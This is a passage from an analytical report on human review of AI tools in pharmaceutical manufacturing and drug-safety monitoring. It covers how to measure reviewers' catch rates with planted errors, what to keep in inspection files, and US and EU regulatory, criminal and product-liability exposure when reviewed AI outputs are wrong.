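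Whether routing works depends on how many of the errors it sends to people. In the first example, suppose the model flags 1,000 of its 10,000 outputs and these contain 180 of the 200 errors. With more time for each output, reviewers might catch 85% of the flagged errors, so 47 errors would get through in total, compared with 60 when they checked everything. If the flagged outputs contain only 120 of the errors, 98 would get through at the same catch rate. The classifier at the packaging site could have been quite confident in its low ratings, and routing would then have kept the worst errors away from reviewers. A company that routes by confidence should also send people every output from an untested site or product, along with a random sample of the rest.

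### Authority and alerts

Reviewers must be able to reject an output and, if errors continue, to stop the tool. Consultant Ballerini (2026), in *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control*, warns that meaningful oversight is impossible in an organisation that discourages people from questioning automated outputs. This opinion is not based on an experiment, but it fits the conditions for effective oversight that Faas and colleagues take from earlier theory: overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions and the motivation to do the job properly.

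Formal authority to stop using an AI tool means little if the work can't continue without it. A company therefore needs a manual procedure to fall back on and enough people who can still rate deviations without AI. Meckstroth wants written rules on when use of the tool must stop and how to resolve disagreements. Managers should also look at what happened after past rejections. If production managers got most of them reversed, reviewers will have learned that there is little point in rejecting anything.

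Alerts on falling correction rates and review times are easy to set up because the system already records both, but they are hard to interpret. Reviewers in the first example make about 12 corrections a month. That number falls to about three if the model's error rate drops to 0.5% and reviewers remain just as careful, or if the model stays the same and their catch rate drops to 20%. Planted errors can be used to distinguish the two cases, because the catch rate on them falls only in the second.

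Makers of injectables often set an action limit three standard deviations above the normal rejection rate, according to Shabushnig. AI review also needs a lower limit on the number of corrections, but this limit becomes unreliable when a good model leaves few errors to correct. A team that averages three corrections a month will make none in about one month out of 20 by chance. Reviewers can also avoid triggering alerts by leaving a document open while they do something else, or by correcting commas. The company should count only substantive corrections and treat an alert as a reason to recheck a sample, not as proof of carelessness.

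### A published pilot of validation review

Published data on human review of AI in drug manufacturing are scarce. *Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation* (Amin, 2026) describes a pilot of two projects on one commercial platform. In one, AI matched a computer system's requirements to tests that would check whether the system met them. In the other, it rated deviations as minor, major or critical. Experts accepted, changed or rejected each suggestion using a "rationale card" that listed the main factors behind it, and quality staff checked the high-risk suggestions. The pilot used old records, covering about 650 requirements and 120 deviations, in a test environment with no effect on live production.

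Validation cycles became 32% shorter on average. The experts' deviation ratings matched the quality department's consensus 90% of the time with AI, compared with 82% without it. In a set of 180 requirements, experts accepted 63% of the AI's top suggestions, edited 28% and rejected 9%.

The time saved is plausible, but the pilot did not measure a catch rate. Nobody planted wrong suggestions, so the pilot cannot show whether the 63% acceptance rate was too high or too low. Acceptance fell by 11 percentage points when Amin hid the rationale cards. The paper treats this as evidence that visible reasoning gives reviewers confidence, but acceptance would also have fallen if the cards had been leading reviewers to accept good and bad suggestions alike.

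Agreement between raters also rose, from 0.71 to 0.85 on kappa, a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect agreement. But people who start from the same suggestion tend to agree even when it is wrong. The comparison with the quality department's consensus is more useful, provided its members had not seen the AI's ratings. Even then, a 90% match leaves about 12 of the 120 deviations with the wrong rating after review.

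One result suggests that the reviewers helped, since kappa was only 0.74 when the AI worked alone. However, that test used just 30 deviations per condition, and the pilot had a single author, who acknowledges the limits of studying two projects on one platform.

Under the pilot's safety rule, the company withdraws a model if its accuracy drops by more than 10% or if experts override more than 20% of its suggestions in two consecutive cycles. The rule needs to define "override" more clearly, because if edits count, the experts overrode 37% of the suggestions for those 180 requirements. It also has no trigger for too few overrides, so a team that had stopped checking would never set it off. A pilot would be more convincing if the company planted 100 wrong suggestions among several thousand routine ones and reported how many the experts caught, with and without the cards.

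### The file for an inspector

Meckstroth recommends documentation from which an inspector can reconstruct why the company considered the tool suitable. His list covers the whole system, including suppliers and data. For the human review of a high-risk tool, the file should contain at least:

- a description of the tool's intended use and risk, the sites and products it covers, and the points where a person decides
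- a procedure that sets out who reviews, which sources they check, when a second person is needed and when use must stop
- training records and qualification results for each reviewer, with errors caught and correct outputs wrongly rejected shown separately
- tests of the reviewers and the AI together under a realistic workload, including the catch rate on planted errors and its confidence interval
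- a log of decisions with reasons for changes and rejections
- results of sampled approvals, and trends by site, product and reviewer
- investigations of alerts, and what the company changed afterwards

The qualification results and planted errors go beyond Meckstroth's list, which includes only more general evidence that human oversight is working. The UK's data protection regulator offers a useful model for the log in the ICO's *Human review*. It wants organisations to record when a reviewer challenged or overrode a system and what the reviewer considered, and to be able to review decisions again if a reviewer proves unreliable.

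An inspector can test such a file by picking one approved rating and tracing how it was reached. The company should be able to produce the original incident report, the AI's proposal, the reviewer's decision and that reviewer's latest qualification result. It should also be able to show how the site's ratings compare with those of other sites.

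## Regulatory and criminal liability after a human has signed

A company or its managers may have broken the law even if the file satisfies an inspector. A reviewer's signature does not excuse a breach of GMP, and a false signature can itself be a violation.

### Adulteration without fault

A breach of GMP makes a drug adulterated under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The definition, in *21 U.S.C. § 351. Adulterated drugs and devices*, does not require carelessness, intent or harm. Another section of the Act prohibits shipping an adulterated drug across state lines, or causing someone else to ship it.

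Suppose an AI-drafted cleaning procedure leaves out a necessary step, and both a subject expert and the quality unit approve it. The drugs made under that procedure may be adulterated even if every tablet passes its tests. Proof that qualified people reviewed the draft is no defence under the Act.

Careful review can still affect whether there is a violation, because GMP largely requires companies to have sound controls and follow them. A wrong date in an internal training outline is probably not a breach. If a classifier rates a serious deviation as minor and so nobody investigates it properly, the company has probably broken the rules, which require a full investigation of errors.

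Outsourcing does not remove a manufacturer's responsibility. FDA regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, and it told Purolea's owner that she was responsible for the quality of her drugs regardless of any agreement with a contract facility. Contractors are responsible too, as FDA stated in *Cosmobeauti Laboratories & Manufacturing Inc* (2023), a warning letter to a Californian contract manufacturer of sunscreen. FDA also told the company that hiring a consultant would not relieve it of its obligations.

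The contractors FDA mentions are production sites, laboratories, packagers and labellers, not software vendors. But a company that cannot pass its responsibility to a laboratory working under GMP is unlikely to be able to pass it to an AI vendor. If a contract packager uses a deviation classifier, the company that owns the product needs to know how the packager's staff review the classifier's ratings.

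### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Violations of the Act are also crimes. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour with up to one year in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show intent, as the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025) explains. The offence becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison, if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead or already has a conviction under the Act.

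The Supreme Court first applied the misdemeanour to a manager under the present Act in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The jury convicted him but not the company. The Court upheld the conviction, although nobody had proved he knew of any wrongdoing. It reasoned that the public cannot protect itself against bad drugs, so the law may place the burden on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". The Court declined to define which employees stand in that relation and left the question to juries.

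The Supreme Court explained the doctrine more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. FDA found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and signs of them again in March 1972. Park testified that he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates and could not have done anything more constructive. But FDA had written to him in 1970 about similar conditions in Philadelphia, where mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

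Applied to drugs, the *Park* decision means that prosecutors must prove three things:

1. Someone shipped an adulterated drug or committed another violation of the Act.
2. The defendant's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly.
3. The defendant failed to do so.

A job title alone is not enough for a conviction. Defendants can also argue that they were "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation, because the Act does not demand what is objectively impossible. They must produce some evidence for this, but the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power.

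The penalties were much heavier in the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa egg producer, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010, salmonella in the company's eggs made an estimated 56,000 Americans ill. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and the government accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

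Two of the three appeal judges upheld the prison sentences. The DeCosters had received positive salmonella tests from their barns and hens for years, but apart from one test in 2009, they did not test the eggs until the law required it. The company had written plans for preventing salmonella, but the barns had almost no records of staff carrying them out. Its food safety plan described tests on the flocks that never took place.

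The judges disagreed about how much fault the law requires. Judge Murphy, who wrote the main opinion, held that the DeCosters need not have known of the violation and found that they had been negligent in any case. Judge Gruender agreed with the result but read *Park* as requiring negligence before a court can convict an officer for a subordinate's act. Judge Beam, in dissent, would not have allowed prison without proof of a guilty mind. The Supreme Court's language in *Park* supports more than one reading because it includes both "some measure of blameworthiness" and the highest standard of foresight and vigilance. It is therefore uncertain whether a court could convict a manager who had taken every reasonable precaution.

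### A manager who knows that review is nominal

No published decision appears to have applied the doctrine to human review of AI, so applying it there is an inference from these cases. In a hypothetical case, a head of quality learns that her reviewers caught only 20 of 100 planted errors and spent less than a minute on most outputs, but she changes nothing. Three months later, the company ships a contaminated batch because a reviewer accepted a "low" rating for a serious deviation.

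She would probably fare badly. She had the authority to slow the work down, retrain the reviewers or stop using the classifier. She learned from the test results, as Park had from the letter about Philadelphia, that she could not rely on the people she had delegated the work to. A prosecutor could also compare her written review procedure with Quality Egg's salmonella plans, since both companies had written safeguards that their staff did not carry out.

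Never measuring the catch rate may not protect a head of quality from liability. The trial judge found that the DeCosters "knew or should have known" of the risks, and they had failed to test the eggs despite repeated warnings from the barns. A head of quality who sees corrections fall to zero and does not ask why would face a similar argument.

She would also struggle to show that she was powerless, because the head of a quality unit normally exercises the unit's authority to reject what it reviews. The defence would be more plausible for a team leader who had asked for more reviewers, reported the poor results and had no power to stop the tool. In that case, the executive who refused the request would be a more likely defendant.

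Arguing that no manager can check 10,000 AI outputs a year would not help much either. In *Park*, the Court said that even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to prevent basic sanitation failures in 16 warehouses. By the same reasoning, a manager who cannot read every output can still decide how many each reviewer receives and whether the reviewer sees the original records. She can also keep the tool out of sites where nobody has tested it.

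A manager who had measured how well the review worked, corrected its weaknesses and still missed an unusual error would be in a much stronger position. On Judge Gruender's reading, a court could not convict her without finding negligence.

It is less clear whether the reviewers themselves could be liable. *Dotterweich* covers everyone with "a responsible share" in the prohibited transaction, which may include people below senior management. Judge Gruender also cited a decision in which the same appeals court applied strict liability to a defendant who personally took part in the violations. A reviewer who approves a wrong specification has arguably taken part, although a reviewer with no say over workload or tools has much less power to prevent the error. Prosecution of a junior reviewer for an honest mistake seems unlikely, but the doctrine does not clearly rule it out.

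### Current prosecution policy

Criminal cases under the Act are uncommon. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, counted 32 prosecutions and 44 convictions under the Act's list of prohibited acts in fiscal year 2026 as of May. The counts cover food, devices and cosmetics as well as drugs, and some of the convictions presumably came from cases filed in earlier years.

Government policy also discourages prosecutions without proof of knowledge. In May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, under which agencies should consider civil or administrative enforcement of strict-liability offences instead of criminal charges. A year later, HHS (2026), FDA's parent department, listed seven strict-liability offences in FDA's area and affirmed that criminal enforcement should prioritise intentional, knowing or willful misconduct.

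This policy protects drug company managers less than it might seem to. Under the order, prosecution is most appropriate for people who know, or can be presumed to know, what a rule requires and choose not to comply. Agencies deciding whether to refer a case should consider whether the person had specialised knowledge or a licence in the industry. The National Law Review therefore expects the order to have less effect in highly regulated industries. A head of quality can hardly claim not to know GMP, and the one in the example also knew that her reviewers were missing most of the errors.

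The order does not change the Act or give defendants any right they can enforce in court, and a later president could revoke it. According to Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025), President Biden revoked a similar order in May 2021, months after Trump issued it. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a different administration may decide whether to prosecute a manager for conduct today.

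### When the signature is the violation

Purolea did not review its AI documents, whereas Cosmobeauti's failure was in how it recorded reviews. Cosmobeauti's quality unit included the owner and a regulatory consultant, and the consultant told FDA investigators that both had backdated review steps on batch records. FDA cited the quality unit for failing to ensure that reviews were recorded when they took place, and said late entries cast doubt on the integrity of the company's production records.

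The letter did not involve AI, and FDA found other serious faults, including missing microbiological tests. FDA had cited similar problems after a 2017 inspection and took their return as a sign that executive management was not exercising adequate control. It told the company to investigate the extent of the inaccuracies in its records and to assess the risk to patients from drugs it had released.

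FDA did not say whether the owner and the consultant had reviewed the records late or not at all. Either way, the records misstated when the review had happened, and that was enough for a violation.

With AI tools, the more likely problem is a correct date on a review that did not take place, because electronic systems record the time automatically. If a reviewer opens a queue of 60 deviation ratings at 4.50 pm and approves the last one at 5 pm, each rating has received an average of ten seconds. If each approval also states that the reviewer compared the rating with the original incident report, that statement is very hard to believe. FDA could treat such entries as false records on the same reasoning, although it does not appear to have done so in a published case about AI.

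Companies need to word the sign-off carefully. "Approved" is so vague that it is hard to prove false, but it is also poor evidence that anyone checked the output. A specific statement such as "I compared this rating with the original report" is much better evidence if it is true, but much more damaging if it is not. The statement should match what the procedure requires, and reviewers need enough time to do what they are signing for.

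### False statements and false claims

Backdating can also turn a misdemeanour into a felony. Subject to Inquiry points out that the intent to defraud or mislead can be directed at FDA as well as at consumers. If managers altered review dates to pass an inspection and the company shipped the adulterated drugs, prosecutors could argue that it shipped them with that intent.

A separate federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. It covers both what a manager tells an investigator and what the company writes in reply to a Form 483. A head of quality could commit this crime by telling an investigator that reviewers compare every AI rating with the original report when she knows that their screen does not show that report, even if every drug the company shipped was sound. She would not have committed it if she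 believed her statement was true.

The False Claims Act applies when federal money is involved, and federal programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid often pay for medicines. It allows the government to recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes another person to submit one. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

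In *Rostholder v. Omnicare* (2014), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a request for payment for an FDA-approved drug is not false solely because a GMP violation made the drug adulterated. The government would need something more, such as a false assurance that mattered to its decision to pay. For example, a company's requests for payment under a federal contract could be false if the contract promised that qualified staff checked every AI-assisted batch decision and the company knew that they did not.

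In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that liability depends on what the defendant actually knew and believed, not on what a reasonable person might have believed. A company whose tests showed that its reviewers caught 85% of errors could honestly assure a buyer that they found most errors. If the tests showed that they caught only 20%, the same assurance would be false. A company that had been warned about its reviewers but gave the assurance without checking would risk a finding of reckless disregard. No published case appears to have applied the Act to human review of AI in drug manufacturing, so this too is an inference.

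### The EU's named persons

EU law assigns some duties to specific individuals. Directive 2001/83/EC, the main EU law on medicines for human use, requires the Qualified Person to certify each batch in a register. Member states enforce this duty through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin. Criminal penalties depend on national law, so the personal risk of signing the same certificate can differ between countries.

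Under Annex 16 of the EU's GMP guide, a Qualified Person who relies on colleagues' work should have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded. If an AI classifier rates a serious deviation low and a colleague accepts the rating, the batch file may contain nothing to alert the Qualified Person. The colleague's signature on the rating is weak assurance. Data on how often reviewers catch wrong ratings and a comparison of ratings between sites would be much better, and a Qualified Person who has never asked for them may find it hard to justify relying on the ratings.

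A company that holds a marketing authorisation must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (side-effect monitoring) permanently and continuously at its disposal. This person must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the monitoring system, not for each case report. If an AI tool codes reports and nobody notices that it misses hospital stays, the failure falls within this person's responsibility even if they signed none of the reports. The company should therefore give them a say in how the tool is tested, how many of its outputs people check and when it must be stopped. The company also has legal duties of its own.

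The EU reformed its pharmaceutical legislation in 2026, and EMA's *New EU pharmaceutical legislation*, last updated in November, describes the reform as comprehensive. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept both roles, so the reform does not appear to remove either. The existing duties apply until member states bring their national laws into line with the new directive. The details could then change, including the penalties, which national law will still largely determine.

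### What real review is worth to a prosecutor

Strict liability still requires a violation, so the best protection is to prevent one. In the earlier example, reviewers with a 70% catch rate stopped 140 of 200 wrong outputs, and none of those 140 could lead to an adulterated batch or a conviction. Reviewers who signed without properly checking the outputs would have provided just as many signatures but stopped almost none of the errors.

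Real review is also evidence against intent, which matters for the felony, false statements and the False Claims Act. A company that rejected bad outputs, investigated their causes and corrected its procedures does not look like it meant to mislead FDA. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company can review deviations carefully and still lie about something else.

Human review can affect how prosecutors treat a company after a violation. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to consider whether a company's compliance programme is well designed, applied in good faith with adequate resources, and effective in practice. Their conclusions influence the form of any settlement or prosecution, the size of the penalty and the obligations that follow. Prosecutors may give credit for a programme that concentrates on the highest risks, even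 if it failed to prevent the violation.

Several of the department's questions apply directly to AI review. Prosecutors may ask what baseline of human decision-making a company uses to assess its AI, how it enforces accountability for the AI's use and how it trains employees. They may also ask whether people with approval authority know what misconduct to look for and when to raise concerns. A company can answer the question about a baseline with a number if it has measured how well its staff rate deviations without AI, but would find it difficult to answer with only a list of approvals.

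According to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*, Justice Department prosecutors will also ask whether a company is vulnerable to schemes that new technology makes possible, such as false approvals and documents generated by AI. In a drug company, a reviewer under pressure might let an AI agent write the reasons for accepting each rating. The log would look more thorough than one written by a person, but it would not show that any person had considered the ratings.

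On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's task force on the subject, highlighted real-time monitoring, independent testing and limits on what AI agents may do. A company could have a reviewer sign every output and still lack all three. Testing reviewers with planted errors comes closer to what he described, particularly if someone outside the review team runs the tests.

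The timing of a company's response also matters. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the department has applied a single policy on enforcement and voluntary self-disclosure to all its corporate criminal cases since March 2026. If a company rechecks a sample of approved ratings and finds that several serious deviations had been approved as low, it can investigate the affected batches and consider reporting any violations before an inspector or an employee does. Under the general criteria, prosecutors also consider what the company has improved by the time they decide whether to bring charges.

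The government could also consider the criteria in a civil investigation under the False Claims Act, according to the trade publication PubKGroup. But the criteria guide decisions about companies, and a good programme does not automatically protect the people who run it. A company might settle on favourable terms because it had tested its reviewers and recorded the results, while a manager who received those results and did nothing could still face charges.

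## Claims by injured patients

Injured patients who seek compensation usually sue the company rather than its managers. How much human review helps the company depends on the legal basis of the claim.

### A warning nine months late

Suppose a company sells a brand-name prescription tablet for migraine in the US and the EU. Over six months it receives 40 serious reports of liver injury, all involving hospitalized patients. Its AI tool codes 30 of them as non-serious because the hospital stays appear only in attached letters. A reviewer can open the letters, but she has 60 reports a day to check and usually reads only the coded fields. She corrects two of the 30 wrong codes and approves the other 28.

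The safety team therefore sees 12 serious cases instead of 40. FDA also learns of the problem late, because companies must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 calendar days but can leave non-serious ones for a periodic report. The company adds a liver warning to the label nine months later than it would have with correct coding. A woman who starts the tablets during those nine months suffers liver failure.

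No court appears to have ruled on a patient's claim over human review of AI inside a drug company. Any prediction about the woman's claims is therefore an inference from general rules and cases about ordinary human mistakes.

### Manufacturing defects

In the US, patients' claims rest mainly on state law, and the details vary. In most states, a manufacturer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, no matter how careful it was. A product has such a defect if it departs from its intended design. The patient must prove the defect and show that it caused the injury.

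The woman has no claim on this basis, because her tablets were made as the company intended. She would have one if the liver injuries had come from a contaminated batch. The coding error would then explain why the company did not recall the batch sooner, but she would not need to prove it. The tablets would be defective even if two people had carefully reviewed every deviation in that batch. Their review might help the company argue that there was no contamination, but not after a laboratory had found the contaminant in a retained sample.

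A wrong specification is harder to classify. If an AI draft sets the limit for an impurity too high and the quality unit approves it, every tablet can meet the company's specification. The company could then argue that the tablets followed the intended design. The patient would reply that the intended design is the one in the application FDA approved. Where the two limits differ, the patient's argument seems stronger.

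### Failure to warn

The woman's more promising claim is that the company failed to warn of the risk. She would have to show that the company knew or should have known about the risk, that the label did not adequately warn of it, and that a proper warning would have prevented her injury. Courts commonly hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, and such an expert would read the letters that came with the reports. All 40 letters were in the company's files, so the company would struggle to argue that it could not have known their contents.

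In most states this claim resembles negligence even when lawyers call it strict liability, because both depend on what the company should have known. California's supreme court set a stricter rule in *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), which allowed strict-liability claims against makers of prescription drugs over risks that were known or scientifically knowable at the time. Reasonable care is not a defense to such a claim, so a conscientious reviewer's approval of the codes would not help the company.

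The company's best argument is that even 40 correctly coded cases would not have justified an earlier warning. One federal labelling rule, cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), requires a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking a drug to a serious hazard. If several million people take the tablets, some will develop liver disease for other reasons, so the company could say that 40 cases were not reasonable evidence of a link. If the jury agreed, the coding error would not have caused the injury, and the quality of the review would no longer matter.

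### Negligence

Review matters most in a negligence claim, because the patient has to prove that the company did not take reasonable care. The jury would hear how the company tested the tool, how many reports each reviewer handled and whether anyone rechecked approved codes. A company that had planted errors to test its reviewers, measured a high catch rate and rechecked a sample of approved codes could persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care. In the example, the reviewer caught two wrong codes out of 30, or about 7%, and had little time to open the letters. If the company had set that workload and never measured the results, it would probably lose.

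A company with a good system can still be liable for a careless reviewer, because US law generally makes employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. If the reviewer had plenty of time and approved the codes without looking at the letters, her carelessness could be enough for the claim. A reviewer who read a badly written letter and misunderstood it may not have been negligent.

### FDA approval as a floor

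In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein, and some of it entered an artery. She developed gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. Giving the drug through a drip almost eliminates this risk. The label warned of gangrene if the drug entered an artery, but it had no specific warning about direct injection. A jury found that Wyeth had been negligent and that the inadequate warnings made Phenergan a defective product. It awarded $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because Levine had already settled with the clinic.

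FDA had approved the label. The trial judge let the jury consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA's requirements but told it that compliance did not establish that the warnings were adequate. Wyeth argued that federal law pre-empted, or overrode, the state law on which Levine's claim relied. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. It held that a manufacturer is responsible for the content of its label at all times. A federal regulation also allows a company to strengthen a warning without waiting for FDA's approval if new information justifies the change, and a new analysis of old reports can count as new information. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and the Court found that Wyeth could have analysed the accumulating data and added a stronger warning.

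Vermont's supreme court described federal labelling requirements as a floor. A company must meet them, but a jury applying state law can still find that it should have done more. One exception is Texas, which presumes that an FDA-approved warning is adequate and lets patients overcome that presumption only in limited ways.

The migraine company would be in a weaker position than Wyeth, which had at least told FDA about the first amputation it learned of, in 1967. Rereading the 28 letters and correcting the codes would produce a new analysis showing a more severe risk, and the company could have done that nine months earlier. An inspector's acceptance of the review procedure would not help much either. If FDA's approval of a label's exact wording does not prove that the warning was adequate, an inspector's approval of the process behind it proves even less.

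### Claims that federal law blocks

A company can defeat a warning claim if federal law prevented it from giving the warning. Wyeth lost on this point because it had no clear evidence that FDA would have rejected a stronger label. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), more than 500 patients alleged that Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax had caused unusual fractures of the thigh bone. FDA had turned down a warning about stress fractures that Merck had proposed. The Supreme Court held that clear evidence must show that the company fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning and that FDA told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this.

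The migraine company would probably lose this defence because of the coding error. Even if it had proposed a liver warning during the nine months and FDA had refused because there were too few serious cases, the company could hardly claim to have fully informed the agency, since FDA would have relied on the wrong codes. If the coding had been right, the same refusal might have protected the company.

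Makers of generic drugs are much better protected, because their labels must match the brand-name product's. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that federal law blocks failure-to-warn claims against them, since they cannot strengthen a warning on their own. Two years later, in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett*, it threw out an award of about $21 million to a woman whom a generic painkiller had severely injured. If the migraine tablet had been a generic, the labelling rules would probably have defeated the patient's warning claim, even if the reviewer had approved every code without looking.

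Federal law also blocks many claims over medical devices that passed FDA's most demanding approval process. In device cases, federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether patients can sue over a failure to report injuries to the agency. Federal law blocks claims that a company defrauded FDA as well, so the woman could not sue simply because the company had given FDA wrong codes. She would do better to rely on the company's duty to warn her doctor.

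### Why a reviewer is not a learned intermediary

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which most states follow, the maker of a prescription drug has to warn the doctor, not the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history, weighs the risks against the benefits and decides what to prescribe. An adequate warning to the doctor meets the company's duty even if the doctor never passes it on. The doctrine generally does not cover medicines sold without a prescription.

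The doctrine would help the migraine company against patients who started the tablets after it changed the label, but not against the woman in the example, because her doctor had received no adequate warning. The company could still argue that a warning would have made no difference. Her claim may well fail if the doctor testifies that he would have prescribed the tablets anyway, without extra tests, but it becomes much stronger if he says he would have ordered monthly liver tests.

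The reviewer's sign-off is the company's own act and does not pass responsibility to anyone else, because courts generally attribute what employees do and learn in their work to their employer. Her position differs from the doctor's, even though the company might also describe her as a trained professional whose independent decision came between the AI and the patient. The doctor works outside the company, owes duties to the patient and can use a warning to protect the patient. The reviewer works for the company and never meets the patient, and in the example her approvals helped to keep the doctor from learning of the risk.

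Even a mistake by someone outside the company does not necessarily relieve it of liability. In Levine's case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted evidence that the physician assistant had given more than the labelled dose and had continued the injection after Levine complained of pain. The jury still rejected Wyeth's argument that the assistant's conduct absolved the company.

### The EU's new liability rules

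*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to earlier ones. Two packs of the same tablets can therefore fall under different rules, depending on when the company first supplied each pack in the EU. Suppose the woman lives in the EU and her pack reached the market in 2027.

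An injured patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires, and a court takes its labelling and instructions into account. Tablets are not defective merely because they can harm the liver, but they could be if the company sells them without a warning that doctors need. A company also cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so it would not be safe to add dozens of vague warnings to make up for an unreliable coding tool.

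The woman normally has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to compensation ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if a slow-developing injury prevented her from suing sooner.

### Disclosure and presumptions

A patient rarely knows how a company processed other people's side-effect reports. Under the European Union's directive, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order can also require the company to compile new documents. In the example, a court could order a list of all liver reports the tool had coded as non-serious, with the reviewer's decision on each. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade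 secrets.

If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the patient shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of injury. A batch made in breach of GMP might qualify. A late side-effect report is less certain to qualify, because the rule it breaks governs reporting rather than the product itself.

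Causation can also be difficult to prove. Once the patient has proved the defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if injuries of that kind typically result from such a defect. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the patient has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive's preamble gives two closely relevant examples of complex causal links: one between a medicine and an illness, and one that would require the patient to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

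The company can rebut each of these presumptions. It might show that the woman had hepatitis before she took the tablets, or that her doctor already knew of the risk from other sources. Proof that a trained reviewer had approved each code would not rebut the presumption of a defect or of causation.

### The defences, and other people's mistakes

Careful human review is not among the defences listed in the European Union's directive. The most relevant defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market or while it was under the manufacturer's control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew. The migraine company did not know how many of the patients had gone to hospital, since its tool and its reviewer had both missed this information. But the information was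 in letters the company had already received, so the defence would probably fail.

The defence would be stronger if the first signs of liver damage had appeared only after the patient's pack was sold and no earlier study could have revealed them. Member states can remove this defence for particular kinds of products, and Spain has long denied it to makers of medicines.

Another defence covers defects caused by compliance with legal requirements. The company could argue that it had to use the approved product information. This argument is unconvincing because nothing required the company to leave out the liver warning, and companies must keep product information up to date and apply for changes when they learn of new risks.

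A third party's mistake does not reduce what the company owes the patient when a defect in the product also contributed to her injury. The company would still be liable in full if a contractor employed the reviewer or if her doctor overlooked early symptoms. It may be able to recover money from others afterwards, but it cannot use a contract to limit its liability to her. A court could, however, reduce or refuse her compensation if she was at fault herself, for example if she had ignored instructions to stop taking the tablets when her skin turned yellow.

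### The coding tool as a product

The new rules also treat software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. In theory, the woman could sue the vendor of the coding tool as well as the drug company. She would have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury through a long chain of events. The vendor might reply that a wrong code is only information, which the European Union does not regard as a product. It is uncertain how courts will distinguish faulty software from the information it produces.

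The vendor would probably also blame the reviewer for approving the codes. She is a third party in relation to the vendor, so her failure to catch the errors would not reduce its liability to the patient if a defect in the tool was also a cause. Her inattention might even help the patient show that the tool was defective. Courts assess a product's safety against its reasonably foreseeable use, which, under the directive's preamble, includes the foreseeable behaviour of a machine operator who loses concentration. A patient could argue by analogy that a vendor should expect tired reviewers to approve plausible codes, especially if its software hides the original letter.

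A drug company that builds its own tool could be in the same position as the vendor. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so the company might be the manufacturer of both the tablets and the tool. This would add little in the example, because the woman already has a simpler claim over the tablets. It could matter if the tablets had no defect but the tool caused harm in another way.

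### National laws and Germany's separate regime

Member states must bring their national laws into line by 9 December 2026. The German Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the Bundestag had passed the law that week. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported that the new law covers apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria is late, as its parliament had not received a government bill by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

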